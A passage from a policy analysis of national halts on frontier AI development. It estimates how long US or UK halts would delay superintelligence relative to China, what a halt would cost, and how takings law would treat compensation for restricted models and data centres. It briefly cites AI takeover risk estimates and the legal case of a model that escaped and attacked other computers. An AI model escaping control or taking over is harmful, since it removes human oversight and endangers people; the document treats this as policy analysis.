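The trends of individual companies give a wider range. On Epoch AI's index, scaling01 calculated that China's Z.ai was gaining 16.2 points a year and Moonshot 13.8, compared with 14.3 for OpenAI and 25 for Anthropic. The two Chinese companies were therefore improving about as fast as OpenAI, but at 55% to 65% of Anthropic's rate. Leaving out a single model, Mythos Preview, lowers Anthropic's rate to 18.1 points and raises that range to between 76% and 90%.

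All these rates come from a period when Chinese companies could read American research and distil American models. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that in September 2026 US agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts said this wasn't the only explanation for China's progress. Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation helps. scaling01 noticed that Chinese models began improving faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in the second half of 2025, which would fit heavy distillation. But catching up is easier than leading, since the leader has already shown what works, and popular tests are easy to train for.

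A US halt would gradually cut off this help. Chinese companies could go on distilling existing American models if the law left them on sale, but they would learn less from them as they caught up. Suppose a Chinese company closed the six-month gap at full speed and then slowed to three-quarters of the American pace once it had nobody to copy. It would need 6 months to close the gap and 32 more to finish, or 38 in total. The delay would be 14 months, only two fewer than if the company had been slow from the start. The length of the delay therefore depends mostly on how fast the follower can advance by itself.

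Chinese companies also help other followers by publishing their models' weights. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best models anyone can download have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average. This makes the couple of years of delay that Scher and colleagues expect from a US–China halt seem optimistic. A company in a third country could download a Chinese model and improve it instead of starting from its own weaker one, though it would still need the researchers and chips to do so.

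Chip supply is the other main influence on the follower's pace. Anthropic argues that better algorithms can't make up for a shortage of chips, because researchers need chips to test ideas and find those algorithms. If the leading models do more of the research, a country with more chips should pull further ahead.

Yet Chinese companies have done well with much less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking used 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in training, less than a hundredth of its estimate for Grok 4. Kimi came out four months later and scored only 2.4 points lower on the index. That gap is about two months of progress, since the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. Distillation may explain part of Kimi's result, and Grok 4's training may have been inefficient. Still, a country with a tenth of the chips would probably advance at much more than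 a tenth of the speed.

A halt could even increase China's chip supply. If American companies no longer needed chips for training, Nvidia would look for other buyers, and cloud companies would have spare computers to rent out. Unless the US restricted both sales and rentals to China, Chinese companies could use some of that computing power to train their models.

### If only the United Kingdom halted

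A British ban would probably cause almost no delay on its own. Britain matters mainly because Google DeepMind, whose models Epoch AI lists as both American and British, has its headquarters in London. But Anthropic and OpenAI would carry on, and both had models ranked at least as high as Google's in late 2026.

Even if Google were in front when the ban began, the delay would last only as long as its lead over the next American company. Such leads can be short. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came out 30 days apart in the summer of 2026, according to scaling01's dates.

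The ban could still disrupt Google. ControlAI's draft exempts work done wholly abroad, so Google's engineers in California could continue a project that had no British part. But a court could treat decisions about funding, staff and technical aims as evidence that someone in London was directing the British part of a project. Google would have to separate its managers as well as its programmers, which could be difficult for a company run from London. Companies could also shorten the delay by moving researchers and computers out of any country that banned their work.

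A British ban could have a larger effect if it persuaded other countries to follow, but the extra effect would come from diplomacy rather than from stopping work in Britain.

### If only the United States halted

An American halt would stop all three leading companies at once, so the delay would depend on how quickly China reached superintelligence. If China were six months behind and moved at the old American pace, the halt would buy six months. Estimates of the gap suggest a range of about four to nine months. If China were six months behind but moved at three-quarters of that pace, a halt that began 24 months before American companies would have reached superintelligence would buy 16 months.

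The lower figures are more likely if Washington leaves existing models on sale and allows chip exports. Chinese companies would then keep most of the advantages that have helped them stay close, and might gain more hardware. They would also move faster if Beijing spent much more on AI after an American halt.

Theft could also shorten the delay. AI Futures Project says American companies are far from being able to protect their models against a foreign government. If China stole the most advanced unreleased model just after the halt began, the gap between the two countries would fall to almost nothing. But without a halt, China could steal a more dangerous model later. The group therefore thinks slowing development while improving security could eventually give the US a larger lead.

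If the US never resumed and China never stopped, a Chinese company would probably build superintelligence first. People who think nobody could control such a system may still value the extra months, but those who mainly fear Chinese control of AI would probably want the pause to last no longer than China needs to catch up with the US.

### If the United States also restricted chips

Export controls could slow the follower during a halt. In the model, lowering its pace from three-quarters of the American pace to half would lengthen the delay from 16 months to 36. No other measure the US could take alone seems likely to add as much.

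However, the US already restricts chip sales to China, and Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier anyway. Any extra delay would have to come from stricter controls. The main options are to close loopholes in chip sales, restrict the rental of American computers, and limit the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines. Anthropic cites an estimate that stronger controls would give the US about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI industry. Anthropic proposes a lead of 12 to 24 months and is counting on these controls to help secure it.

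That lead depends on American companies continuing to advance, so a government couldn't add it to the delay from a halt that began today. If the US first secured a 12-month lead and then halted when superintelligence was 24 months away, a follower working at three-quarters of the US pace would need 48 months to get there, a delay of 24 months. But American companies would have brought superintelligence closer before the halt.

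Controls also work slowly, because Chinese companies would keep the chips they already had and could continue training large models, though this would leave fewer chips for experiments and serving customers. Over several years, China might learn to make better chips itself. Anthropic sees little sign of that so far, and notes that China can't yet make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need.

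### What governments could do with the time

Even a six-month delay would help with work that had already begun. Companies could improve security at their data centres, and researchers could test existing models more thoroughly. Defenders could use those models to repair software before attackers had better ones. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, with access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month of 2026 than in all of 2025.

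A delay may help more if it comes later. AI Futures Project thinks a slowdown matters most during rapid automated progress, when a mistake would be more dangerous and AI systems could do more of the safety research. In its hypothetical example, careful regulation cuts the risk of an AI takeover from 75% to around 40% while keeping the US ahead of China, which shows why the group would value even a year's delay. But a government that waits might not recognise the right moment until it had passed.

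Six months would be too short to design an inspection system from scratch, but it might be enough to start enforcing a treaty that the major powers had already agreed on. Scher and colleagues' timetable allows 100 days to secure all but the smallest clusters. Aguirre's registration of training runs and controls on chips would take longer to set up, about a year. A government that expected its halt to delay superintelligence by only six months would need to start that work well before the halt began.

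## What a halt would cost the country that adopts it

A country that halted AI development for a year would lose some investment, jobs and productivity growth. Its AI companies would be worth less and pay less tax. Its armed forces and its influence abroad might weaken, and its people would wait longer for any medical or scientific advances that better AI would bring. How much it lost would depend mostly on whether people could keep using existing models and import better ones.

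The estimates below assume that companies could still legally use existing models and import newer ones. That isn't certain under the US bill, because its list of precursors could cover models already on sale. Halting alone would cost Britain far less than it would cost the United States. British companies mostly use American models, which would keep improving. American companies would have nothing better to import until Chinese developers overtook the last American models, perhaps a year later.

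### How much AI investment adds to the US economy

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent about $97 billion on buildings and equipment in 2020. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects that they will spend more than $800 billion in 2026. That is about 2.5% of US GDP, although some of the money goes to data centres abroad.

Van Nieuwerburgh estimated in September that building America's AI data centres and their power supplies would take $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. That averages 3.6% of GDP a year, a larger share than railways or electrification took. A later draft lowered the estimate to nearly $9 trillion, or 3.2% of GDP. Greenstein (2026), in *The 3 Percent Data Center Scenario Is Not a Forecast*, objects that the estimate depends on companies carrying out their plans, and considers half that amount plausible.

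Economists disagree much more about how far this spending raises growth, mainly because of imports. GDP measures what a country produces. If an American company buys a $30,000 chip made in Taiwan, investment rises by $30,000, but statisticians subtract the $30,000 import, so US GDP stays the same.

Estimates that don't subtract imports are high. Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, calculated that technology investment accounted for 50.2% of US growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026. The Harvard economist Jason Furman put the share at 92% for the first half of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *AI Added Basically Zero to US Economic Growth Last Year*. The article's title comes from Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs, who thinks AI investment contributed "basically zero" to growth in 2025.

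An estimate by three economists at the Federal Reserve Board falls between these extremes. They estimated that AI spending contributed 0.73 percentage points to annualised growth of 2.1% in the first quarter of 2026, after subtracting 0.45 points for net imports of computers and parts, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). For the third quarter, when annualised growth was 3.4%, Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) found that AI-related imports offset almost all of the contribution from computers and software. At the high end, Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo puts the recent contribution at 1.3 points, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026).

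The estimates that subtract imports are better for judging what a halt would cost, because many of the factories that would lose orders are in Asia. South Korea's exports in September were more than 80% higher than a year earlier, largely because of AI.

Some American workers and money would also move to other uses. Baker (2026) argues in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that AI is crowding out other investment. Businesses in several parts of the country can't find construction workers, and computer prices rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter. A builder who lost a data centre contract might soon be working on a hospital, though a specialist in training large models would find it harder to get equivalent work.

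A halt on development wouldn't stop all AI investment either, because companies would still need computers to serve their customers.

### Share prices, debt and tax

In late 2025, the seven largest American technology companies made up about a third of the S&P 500's value, though AI was only one reason investors valued them so highly. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that current prices depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations" for AI companies.

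If a halt delayed profits by a year, and investors wanted a return of 10% a year, those profits would be worth about 9% less today. Every $10 trillion of share value that depended on future models would fall by about $900 billion. Most of this loss is the same as the fall in output, because a share price is investors' estimate of future profits.

A sudden fall in share prices could still do extra damage. Baker thinks their rise has driven much of the growth in consumer spending, so households might cut back. The companies have also borrowed heavily. Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that large technology companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), AI financing has become complex,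 circular and opaque, which makes it easier for financial trouble to spread.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has modelled what might happen if investors lost confidence in AI. In its worst scenario, global growth is up to 1.3 percentage points lower in 2028, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026). The IMF's *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech Driven Boom* (2026) describes a milder scenario, in which a moderate fall in AI shares and tighter credit reduce global growth by 0.4%.

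Neither scenario involves a legal halt. In the worse one, AI or its profits fall short of expectations. If investors knew that a halt would last exactly a year, they could expect the profits to arrive later. The pause in the US bill has no end date, so they would find it much harder to price.

### What later productivity and cures are worth

The IMF thinks AI could add between 0.1 and 0.8 percentage points a year to global growth over the medium term, according to fnnews (2026). The estimate covers all gains from AI, including those that companies would still make during a halt as they learn to use existing models, such as the time a law firm saves by adopting a chatbot.

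The range would be much too low if AI could soon do most human work. But supporters of a halt think that is also when the danger would be greatest, so both the cost and the benefit of waiting would be larger.

The value of medical advances is harder to estimate. IFP cites cures for diseases as a reason not to slow AI lightly, but gives no figure for their value. A ban on frontier training could still allow specialised medical AI. IFP also suggests that companies could move staff and computers from the riskiest automated research to applied tools like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A halt that led companies to do this might speed up some medical research while delaying more general AI.

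### A one-year halt in the United States

The table gives a rough calculation for an American economy of about $32 trillion a year. The investment figures are Greenstein's and Van Nieuwerburgh's, and the productivity figures come from the IMF's range. The share of spending that stays in the US is based on the Federal Reserve economists' estimate, in which 0.73 of the 1.18 points remained after subtracting computer imports. The other figures are assumptions.

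| | **Low** | **High** |
|---|---|---|
| AI investment as a share of GDP | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| Share of that investment the halt stops | 25% | 50% |
| Share that would have paid for American output | 62% | 62% |
| Share of idle workers and money that find no other use | 50% | 100% |
| **Output lost during the halt** | **$40 billion** | **$320 billion** |
| Yearly productivity gain from AI | 0.1% | 0.8% |
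| Share of the gain that needs new models | 50% | 100% |
| Time taken to make up the lost year | 2 years | 5 years |
| **Output lost until productivity catches up** | **$32 billion** | **$1.3 trillion** |
| **Total** | **$72 billion** | **$1.6 trillion** |

The total loss is between $200 and $4,600 per American. Federal, state and local governments collect roughly a quarter of GDP in tax, so they would bear about a quarter of the loss.

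The $40 billion to $320 billion is a permanent loss, because idle people can't go back and do the work they missed. The productivity gain is only delayed. Once companies have made up the lost year, the economy is as large as it would have been, but people never get back the extra income they missed in the meantime. In the high case, the total depends most on how quickly companies catch up. If they took two years instead of five, it would fall from $1.6 trillion to about $830 billion.

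If the halt set off a crash as bad as the IMF's worst scenario, and the US suffered the same 1.3-point fall as the world, the $320 billion would rise to about $420 billion.

Some medical losses would also be permanent. About three million Americans die each year. If new AI would have led to treatments that cut deaths by 1%, getting those treatments a year late would mean about 30,000 more deaths.

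### A one-year halt in the United Kingdom

Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, says AI investment is helping the British economy hold up better than expected (EconoTimes, *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability*, 2026). He thinks the effect is strongest in business services. Most of those firms use AI rather than build it, so a ban on development would hardly affect them.

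Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers worldwide, so the number in Britain is probably small. For a low estimate, suppose a British halt puts 1,000 people out of work who each add £300,000 a year to the economy, and half quickly find equally productive jobs. Suppose also that British companies lose no productivity because they keep using the latest American models. The loss is then £150 million a year, or about £2 per person.

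For a high estimate, suppose 10,000 people, including support staff, each add £500,000 a year to the economy and none finds other work. That costs £5 billion a year. Investors also cancel £10 billion of data centres, a third of which would have paid for British work, at a cost of £3.3 billion. Foreign companies worried about the new law keep some models out of Britain, so the country misses a tenth of a 0.8% productivity gain for five years. In an economy of about £3.1 trillion, that comes to about £12 billion.

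The high total is £21 billion, or £300 a person. More than half of it comes from the assumption about foreign models, so the government could avoid most of the cost by making clear that importing ordinary AI remained legal.

The calculation leaves out the chance that researchers who moved to California during the halt would stay there. That could be Britain's largest permanent loss, since Google DeepMind's presence in London attracts other AI companies.

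### How much risk a halt would have to remove

To compare these costs with the danger, a government needs a value for the lives at stake. American officials value each death a safety rule prevents at about $13 million, and British officials use roughly £2 million. Valuing a whole population this way is crude, because the figures come from small risks to individuals. It also ignores people abroad and future generations, so it probably understates what a catastrophe would cost.

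A halt is worth its cost if

*p* × *f* × *V* > *C*

where *p* is the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone in the country, *f* is the fraction by which the halt lowers that chance, *V* is the value of all the lives and *C* is the cost of the halt.

*V* is about $4,500 trillion for the United States and £140 trillion for the United Kingdom. The next table uses the high cost for each country. For the US it also includes the 30,000 deaths from delayed treatments, which raise *C* to about $2 trillion.

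| **Chance of catastrophe without the halt** | **Cut a US halt must achieve** | **Cut a UK halt must achieve** |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.44% of the risk | 0.15% of the risk |
| 1% | 4.4% of the risk | 1.5% of the risk |
| 0.1% | 44% of the risk | 15% of the risk |
| 0.01% | Not worth the cost | Not worth the cost |

If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, a US halt is worth its cost if it lowers that chance to 9.956%. It would be surprising if six months of extra safety work achieved less than that. If the chance is one in ten thousand, even a halt that removed the whole risk would cost more than it saved. But if the halt cost only $72 billion, the low estimate, removing about a sixth of that risk would be enough to justify it.

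The British halt would need to achieve much less to be worthwhile, because it would cost much less. But it would hardly delay superintelligence, so its only benefit might be any influence its example had on other countries.

*f* can also be negative. In Carlsmith's hypothetical race, extinction is more likely if the less careful country wins. A careful country that dropped out of that race would bear the burden of halting and make everyone less safe. People who accept 10% as a reasonable estimate of the risk can therefore disagree completely about whether a country should halt alone, because that depends on the sign of *f*.

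### Models of growth and extinction

Economists have also weighed faster growth against extinction in formal models. Much depends on how quickly people get less out of additional wealth.

Suppose people value a year of life at six times what they consume in that year, and superintelligence will make everyone ten times richer if it doesn't kill them. If each doubling of consumption *c* adds the same amount to well-being, well-being can be written as 6 + ln *c*, with today's consumption set at 1. A tenfold increase in consumption raises well-being from 6 to 8.3, so people should accept up to a 28% risk of extinction to get it. If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, the formula is 7 − 1/*c*. Well-being then rises only to 6.9, and people should accept at most a 13% risk. Even infinite wealth would raise that limit only to 14%.

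*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) concludes that a benevolent planner with realistic attitudes to risk would avoid transformative AI in nearly all its scenarios unless the technology was "almost" completely safe. The paper also finds that society spends far too little on AI safety, even when well-being keeps rising without limit.

This is a good argument for not building superintelligence until it is very safe, but it doesn't show that one country should halt alone, because the planner in the model acts for everyone and has no rivals. A one-year halt also gives up much less than a permanent one, and removes risk only if it changes what happens afterwards.

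*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a pause by an AI lab. During the pause, the lab's existing AI system still poses some risk. But the lab's computing power keeps growing, so when work resumes, the lab moves through the later, more dangerous stages faster and spends less time exposed to each.

In the paper's main scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the total hazard during the pause but cuts 0.201 from it afterwards. If the chance of avoiding a catastrophe were 50% without the pause, the pause would raise it to about 59%. A pause that starts after about month 13 increases the total hazard, because the lab spends the year with a more dangerous model.

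These figures assume that researchers learn nothing during the pause. The AI Futures Project expects them to learn most late in development, so it would slow down most at that stage, which is when a pause does harm in this model. The model could also be wrong about catching up. If the danger rises faster than the speed of development, a lab that rushed through the later stages would add to the risk.

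### What a rival would gain

If the United States halted alone, only part of its loss would be China's gain, though opponents often treat all of it that way. China would gain customers who wanted better AI than American companies could sell, and it might gain a military advantage. But an American construction worker who sits idle for a year doesn't make China richer, and Asian chip factories would lose orders too.

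The American armed forces could keep using existing models, so they wouldn't get weaker in absolute terms. But a Chinese model that was better at finding software flaws could leave American networks exposed. Carlsmith worries that restraint could give authoritarian governments an advantage. Productivity would probably recover after a halt, but a country that lost its military lead might never get it back. Nobody can put a convincing price on that risk, so the totals above exclude it. Britain has less to lose because it has little frontier AI of its own and relies more on its allies.

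If Chinese models overtook the frozen American ones, the US government could let American companies use them, which would restore some of the lost productivity but send the profits to China. Or it could ban them on security grounds, and American companies would fall behind foreign competitors that used better AI.

A halt could also become riskier for the country the longer it lasts, even if its rival halted too. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a joint pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind, and assumes that the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start. After two years, growth in computing power and the spread of knowledge would reduce this to less than six months, even if both countries had kept their promises until then. The leader would have less than half as long to notice cheating and respond. A rival that had never paused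 would probably have caught up well before the two years were over.

In the same model, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if the countries race, so the model hardly supports racing. But it suggests that a country pausing alone should review the decision often, because the security it gives up could be worth more in the second year than in the first.

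## Compensation and exemptions for companies already at the frontier

Much of the cost of a halt would fall on the shareholders of a few companies. A government could compensate them or exempt systems that existed before the new law (grandfathering). Compensation would move the loss from shareholders to taxpayers without reducing the cost to the country, but it could affect whether the law survived in court and how much companies built before it took effect. ControlAI's UK draft provides for neither, and Sanders and Casar mention neither in their summary of the US bill.

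### What companies could lose

A trained model earns nothing if nobody is allowed to run it. Chips and buildings would keep more of their value, because a company can sell the chips or use them to serve customers. This matters because most of the money is in hardware. Data & Society (2026) estimates that the five largest technology companies put about $342 billion into AI and data centres in 2025.

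Companies also have trade secrets, such as their methods for preparing data, which would be worth little if nobody were allowed to train a large model. A developer that had rented 100,000 chips for five years might still owe the rent. The profits that investors expected from future models would probably be the largest loss and have the least legal protection.

### Four ways to treat existing models

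Under the US bill's rule on precursors, a company might have to alter or destroy models it had built legally. Legislators have four main options:

| | **What the company may do** | **Effect on safety** | **Effect on competition** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exempt the model** | Run it and keep improving it | Development continues by further training | Strongly favours incumbents |
| **Freeze it** | Run it without further training | Present dangers remain, but grow more slowly | Favours incumbents until rivals catch up |
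| **Remove capabilities** | Run it once dangerous abilities are gone | Depends on whether the removal lasts | Favours companies that can afford the work |
| **Destroy it** | Nothing | Removes the danger from that model | Puts incumbents and newcomers on a similar footing |

Freezing existing models fits best with a ban on large training runs, because customers keep the service they already use. But a frozen model can still help with AI research, and engineers can make it more useful by giving it better tools. Removing capabilities is unreliable, though it sounds more precise. In 2024 and 2025, researchers repeatedly restored abilities that developers thought they had removed, often with only a little further training. Destroying a model works only if the company holds every copy, which rules out models that thousands of people have downloaded.

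Exemptions can also make old property more valuable. When Congress banned machine guns in 1986, it exempted those that people already owned lawfully. That fixed the supply, and the exempted guns now sell for tens of thousands of dollars. If a law let companies keep today's frontier models but stopped anyone from training new ones, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would benefit in a similar way. A legislature could limit that benefit by ending the exemption after a few years, taxing the extra profits or making the companies license their models to competitors at a regulated price.

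An exemption can also lead companies to rush to qualify for it. Gun manufacturers increased production before the 1994 ban on semi-automatic weapons took effect, because the law exempted weapons they had already made. To avoid this, legislators could exempt only models that companies had finished training by the day the bill was published.

### When the US government has to pay

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Courts treat seizing property very differently from restricting its use.

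In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a programme that made raisin growers hand over part of their crop, 47% in one year, to keep prices stable. The Court ruled that the government must pay when it takes personal property, just as it must for a house. It accepted that a limit on production might have cost the growers just as much without requiring the government to pay them. Similarly, the government would owe market value for chips it seized from a data centre, but might owe nothing if it only barred the owner from training large models on them.

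This distinction also explains why Sanders's proposal to take half the stock of major AI companies is much more vulnerable in court than his ban. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, argues that the stock plan would violate the Takings Clause.

For restrictions on use, courts usually apply a test from *Penn Central*, a 1978 case. They consider how much money the owner lost, whether the law upset the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and the character of the government's action. In that case, New York City had stopped a railway company from building an office tower above Grand Central Terminal. The company lost, partly because it could still run the station and earn a reasonable return.

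A stricter rule applies to a total loss. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), a state law prevented a man from building houses on two beachfront lots, and a trial court had found that this made them worthless. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a state must pay when it removes all economic use of land, unless property or nuisance law already forbade that use. Under this exception, for example, a state could make an owner remove a nuclear plant from an earthquake fault without compensation, even if nobody had known about the fault.

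### A data centre that can run models but not train them

The owner of a data centre would probably lose a claim for compensation over a ban on large training runs. Suppose a site cost $35 billion, like the one at New Carlisle, and half its chips were for training. If that half lost 60% of its value when it switched to serving customers, the owner would lose $10.5 billion, or 30% of the total. Courts have denied compensation for much larger percentage losses. In 1915 the US Supreme Court let Los Angeles ban a brickworks from a residential area without compensation, although the owner said the land would lose 92.5% of its value, falling from $800,000 to $60,000.

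The owner might ask the court to consider only the half built for training. The U.S. Supreme Court admitted in *Lucas* that its rule doesn't make clear which property to measure the loss against. But the training half could still earn money, so the owner's loss would not be total.

AI companies would also find it hard to argue that a restriction was unforeseeable, because they have publicly promised to hold back if AI became too dangerous. But the federal government has encouraged them to build data centres, which would help their case.

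A pause is less likely than a permanent ban to require the government to compensate companies. In 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking of property that the government had to pay for, because planners needed time to write rules. The US bill's pause has a similar purpose, though a court might not accept that justification if the new department took many years to write its rules.

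Suppliers would have even weaker claims. After the attacks of September 2001, the federal government took over airport security, and a security company lost its contracts with airlines. The courts refused to compensate it because the law was aimed at the airlines' responsibilities, not the company's contracts. They would probably also refuse to compensate Nvidia if a halt led an AI company to cancel an order for chips.

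### An order to destroy model weights

Weights are harder to classify than chips. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that copyright and patents generally don't protect weights, so companies rely on trade secret law. That gives them a constitutional argument, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 case about pesticides, that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Under that ruling, the government could owe a company compensation for using its safety data to approve a competitor's product if it had promised to keep the data secret.

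Without a promise of secrecy, the pesticide company had no claim, because it had given up its data in exchange for permission to sell a dangerous product. In the raisin case, the U.S. Supreme Court said this reasoning did not apply to ordinary goods such as raisins. Frontier AI is easier to compare with pesticides, so a regulator could probably require a company to submit technical details before granting a training licence. The law should avoid promising to keep those details secret permanently.

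Destroying a model wouldn't reveal its secrets, but the owner would lose it completely. The closest precedents concern bump stocks, devices that let a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. After a gunman used them to kill 58 people in Las Vegas in 2017, the US government classified them as machine guns and gave owners 90 days to destroy or surrender them.

In *McCutchen v. United States* (2021), a federal appeals court refused to compensate owners of bump stocks, which a federal rule had classified as machine guns. The court assumed that the rule correctly interpreted the 1986 machine-gun ban. On that reading, nobody had ever had a right to keep the devices, because the ban was older than they were. The court did not decide whether the government must pay when it newly bans possession of something that was legal.

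The Supreme Court then struck down the rule in 2024, ruling that bump stocks were not machine guns, which revived the claims. In *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States* (2026), the Court of Federal Claims allowed the manufacturer Slide Fire to seek payment for more than 85,000 devices. Slide Fire valued them at $350 to $1,200 each, or about $30 million to $102 million in total. It could also argue that the rule had taken its patents by making them useless, but it could not recover lost revenue.

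This is only moderately encouraging for AI companies. The U.S. Court of Federal Claims allowed the claims to proceed but did not decide that Slide Fire should win, and the rule in question was unlawful. In August, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit confirmed in *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States* (2026) that there was still no final judgment.

The bump-stock cases give supporters of a ban a reason to legislate early. If Congress forbids a kind of model before anyone builds one, a company that builds it anyway has little claim to compensation. The wording also matters, because the judges in *McCutchen v. United States* relied on how specific the machine-gun ban was. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would probably protect the government from such claims better than a ban on anything that "could lead to" superintelligence.

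If a model was legal when the company built it, the government's best defence against paying compensation would be that the model was dangerous. The U.S. Supreme Court recognises that officials may destroy property without paying when they must, for example to stop a fire from spreading. This exception might cover a model that had escaped and attacked other computers, but it probably wouldn't cover one that was merely large, and Congress couldn't change that just by writing in the law that such models were dangerous. The government's case would also be weaker if similar companies could keep similar models, so a generous exemption for some companies could make it more expensive to destroy other companies' models.

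Any payment would normally be based on the model's market value, not the profits its owner hoped to make. If a competitor could build an equally good model for $500 million, a court might set the payment closer to that than to many billions. However, the market value could be much higher if the model had a long lead over its competitors.

Musser recommends giving companies a way to claim compensation, such as arbitration, before they go to court. A federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies reveal their ingredients, partly because the law offered no compensation. With an arbitration scheme, the government might have to compensate a company for destroying its model, but a court would be less likely to strike down the whole ban.

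### British bans with and without payment

Companies can ask British courts to declare that an Act of Parliament violates the European Convention on Human Rights, but the courts can't strike the Act down. Companies can then take their case to the European Court of Human Rights. Article 1 of the Convention's first protocol protects the "possessions" of businesses as well as people.

If a state takes someone's possessions, it must normally pay an amount reasonably related to their value. If it only controls how the owner uses them, it may not have to pay, but it must strike a fair balance between the public interest and the burden on the owner. Judges give governments a lot of freedom to decide where that balance lies.

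Parliament has often paid when a ban made people give up lawful property. After a gunman killed 16 children and their teacher in Dunblane in 1996, Parliament banned almost all private handguns in Great Britain. Owners handed in about 162,000 of them, and the government paid roughly £90 million in compensation. The payments covered guns and equipment but not dealers' lost business. When a gun distributor complained to the European Court of Human Rights, the court rejected the case, partly because future income is not a possession.

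England and Wales banned fur farming from 2003 and paid mink farmers for closing their businesses. The farmers successfully challenged the first payment scheme, so the government had to write another. But Parliament offered no compensation when it banned hunting with dogs in 2004, and the courts upheld that ban even though it hurt people who earned their living from hunting.

A British data centre that could still run models would therefore have a weak claim to compensation, but a company that had to destroy a legally built model would have a much stronger one, similar to the handgun owners' claim.

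ControlAI's draft avoids part of this problem by ordering destruction only after a conviction. States can confiscate property used in crime, and in 1976 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that Britain could seize and destroy copies of a book it considered obscene. But the draft's forfeiture clause covers hardware as well as models, and has no exception for innocent owners. If a start-up trained an illegal model on chips rented from Amazon, the draft, read literally, would require the judge to confiscate the chips and order their destruction, unless the authorities needed them as evidence. Parliament could easily fix this by letting innocent owners recover their hardware once officials had erased the model.

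The Home Secretary could use an emergency direction to stop a company that had broken no law. The draft requires the Home Secretary to consider the effect on the company and whether a milder measure would work, which would help the government defend the direction in court. But if the Home Secretary kept renewing the direction for several years, a judge might decide that it was unfair to make one company bear the whole cost.

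### What Germany paid to close its nuclear plants

Germany's nuclear phase-out is probably the best guide to how a European government could close a legal industry because of its dangers. A 2002 law let each nuclear plant produce a fixed amount of electricity before it closed. In late 2010 parliament extended the plants' lives by an average of 12 years. After the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, parliament reversed the extension and set a closing date for every plant.

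In 2016 Germany's Constitutional Court upheld most of the new law. It ruled that the law wasn't an expropriation, because the state had not acquired anything, and that legislators could respond to public concern even if German reactors had not become more dangerous. But the court required the government to provide some remedy for companies that could no longer use all the electricity allowances they had received in 2002, and for investments they had made between the 2010 extension and the reversal.

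The German government and four energy companies settled in 2021 for about €2.4 billion. This was far less than the companies had hoped to earn from their nuclear plants, and most of it compensated them for promises the state had broken. A government that issues a ten-year training licence and cancels it after two years might have to pay similar compensation. Governments would be wise to state in every licence that it can be withdrawn if the danger increases. US bump-stock owners lost their compensation case in 2021 partly because an official handbook had warned them that approvals could change.

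Vattenfall, a Swedish state-owned company, had also claimed more than €4 billion from Germany before an international tribunal, and dropped the case as part of the settlement. Many investment treaties let foreign investors bring such claims without going through national courts. Tribunals often reject these claims if a government has acted in good faith to protect the public. In 2016, for example, the tobacco company Philip Morris lost a case against Uruguay over health warnings on cigarette packets.

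Britain and the United States have no investment treaty, so Google's American parent could not use one to challenge a British ban. It might try to claim through a subsidiary in a country that has a treaty with Britain. Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company to bring a similar claim against Australia, but the tribunal dismissed the case because Philip Morris had reorganised when the dispute was already foreseeable. AI companies would therefore need the right corporate structure well before a ban looked likely.

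### Whether to pay companies to stop

A government could offer companies more compensation than the courts require, to weaken opposition to a ban or persuade them to stop before one began. This would be expensive. The five largest technology companies will probably invest about $1.1 trillion in 2025 and 2026 combined. If a ban reduced the value of those investments by a fifth, compensating the companies for the loss would cost about $230 billion, not including any payment for models or expected profits.

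The prospect of compensation could also encourage companies to build more. Suppose a company is considering a $1 billion data centre that will be worth $1.3 billion without a ban but only $400 million with one. If the chance of a ban is 40%, the expected value is $940 million, so the company doesn't build. If the government promises to refund any loss, the data centre is worth $1 billion even after a ban. The expected value rises to $1.18 billion, so the company builds.

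Refusing compensation avoids this problem and might slow investment before a ban passes. But companies with hundreds of billions of dollars at risk would fight the ban much harder. A reasonable compromise would compensate them only for investments made before a fixed date, such as the day the government announced its plan, and pay a share of what they spent rather than what they hoped to earn. US courts already use a similar principle for land. The Supreme Court noted in *Horne* that judges have ignored increases in value caused by speculation about what the government would pay.

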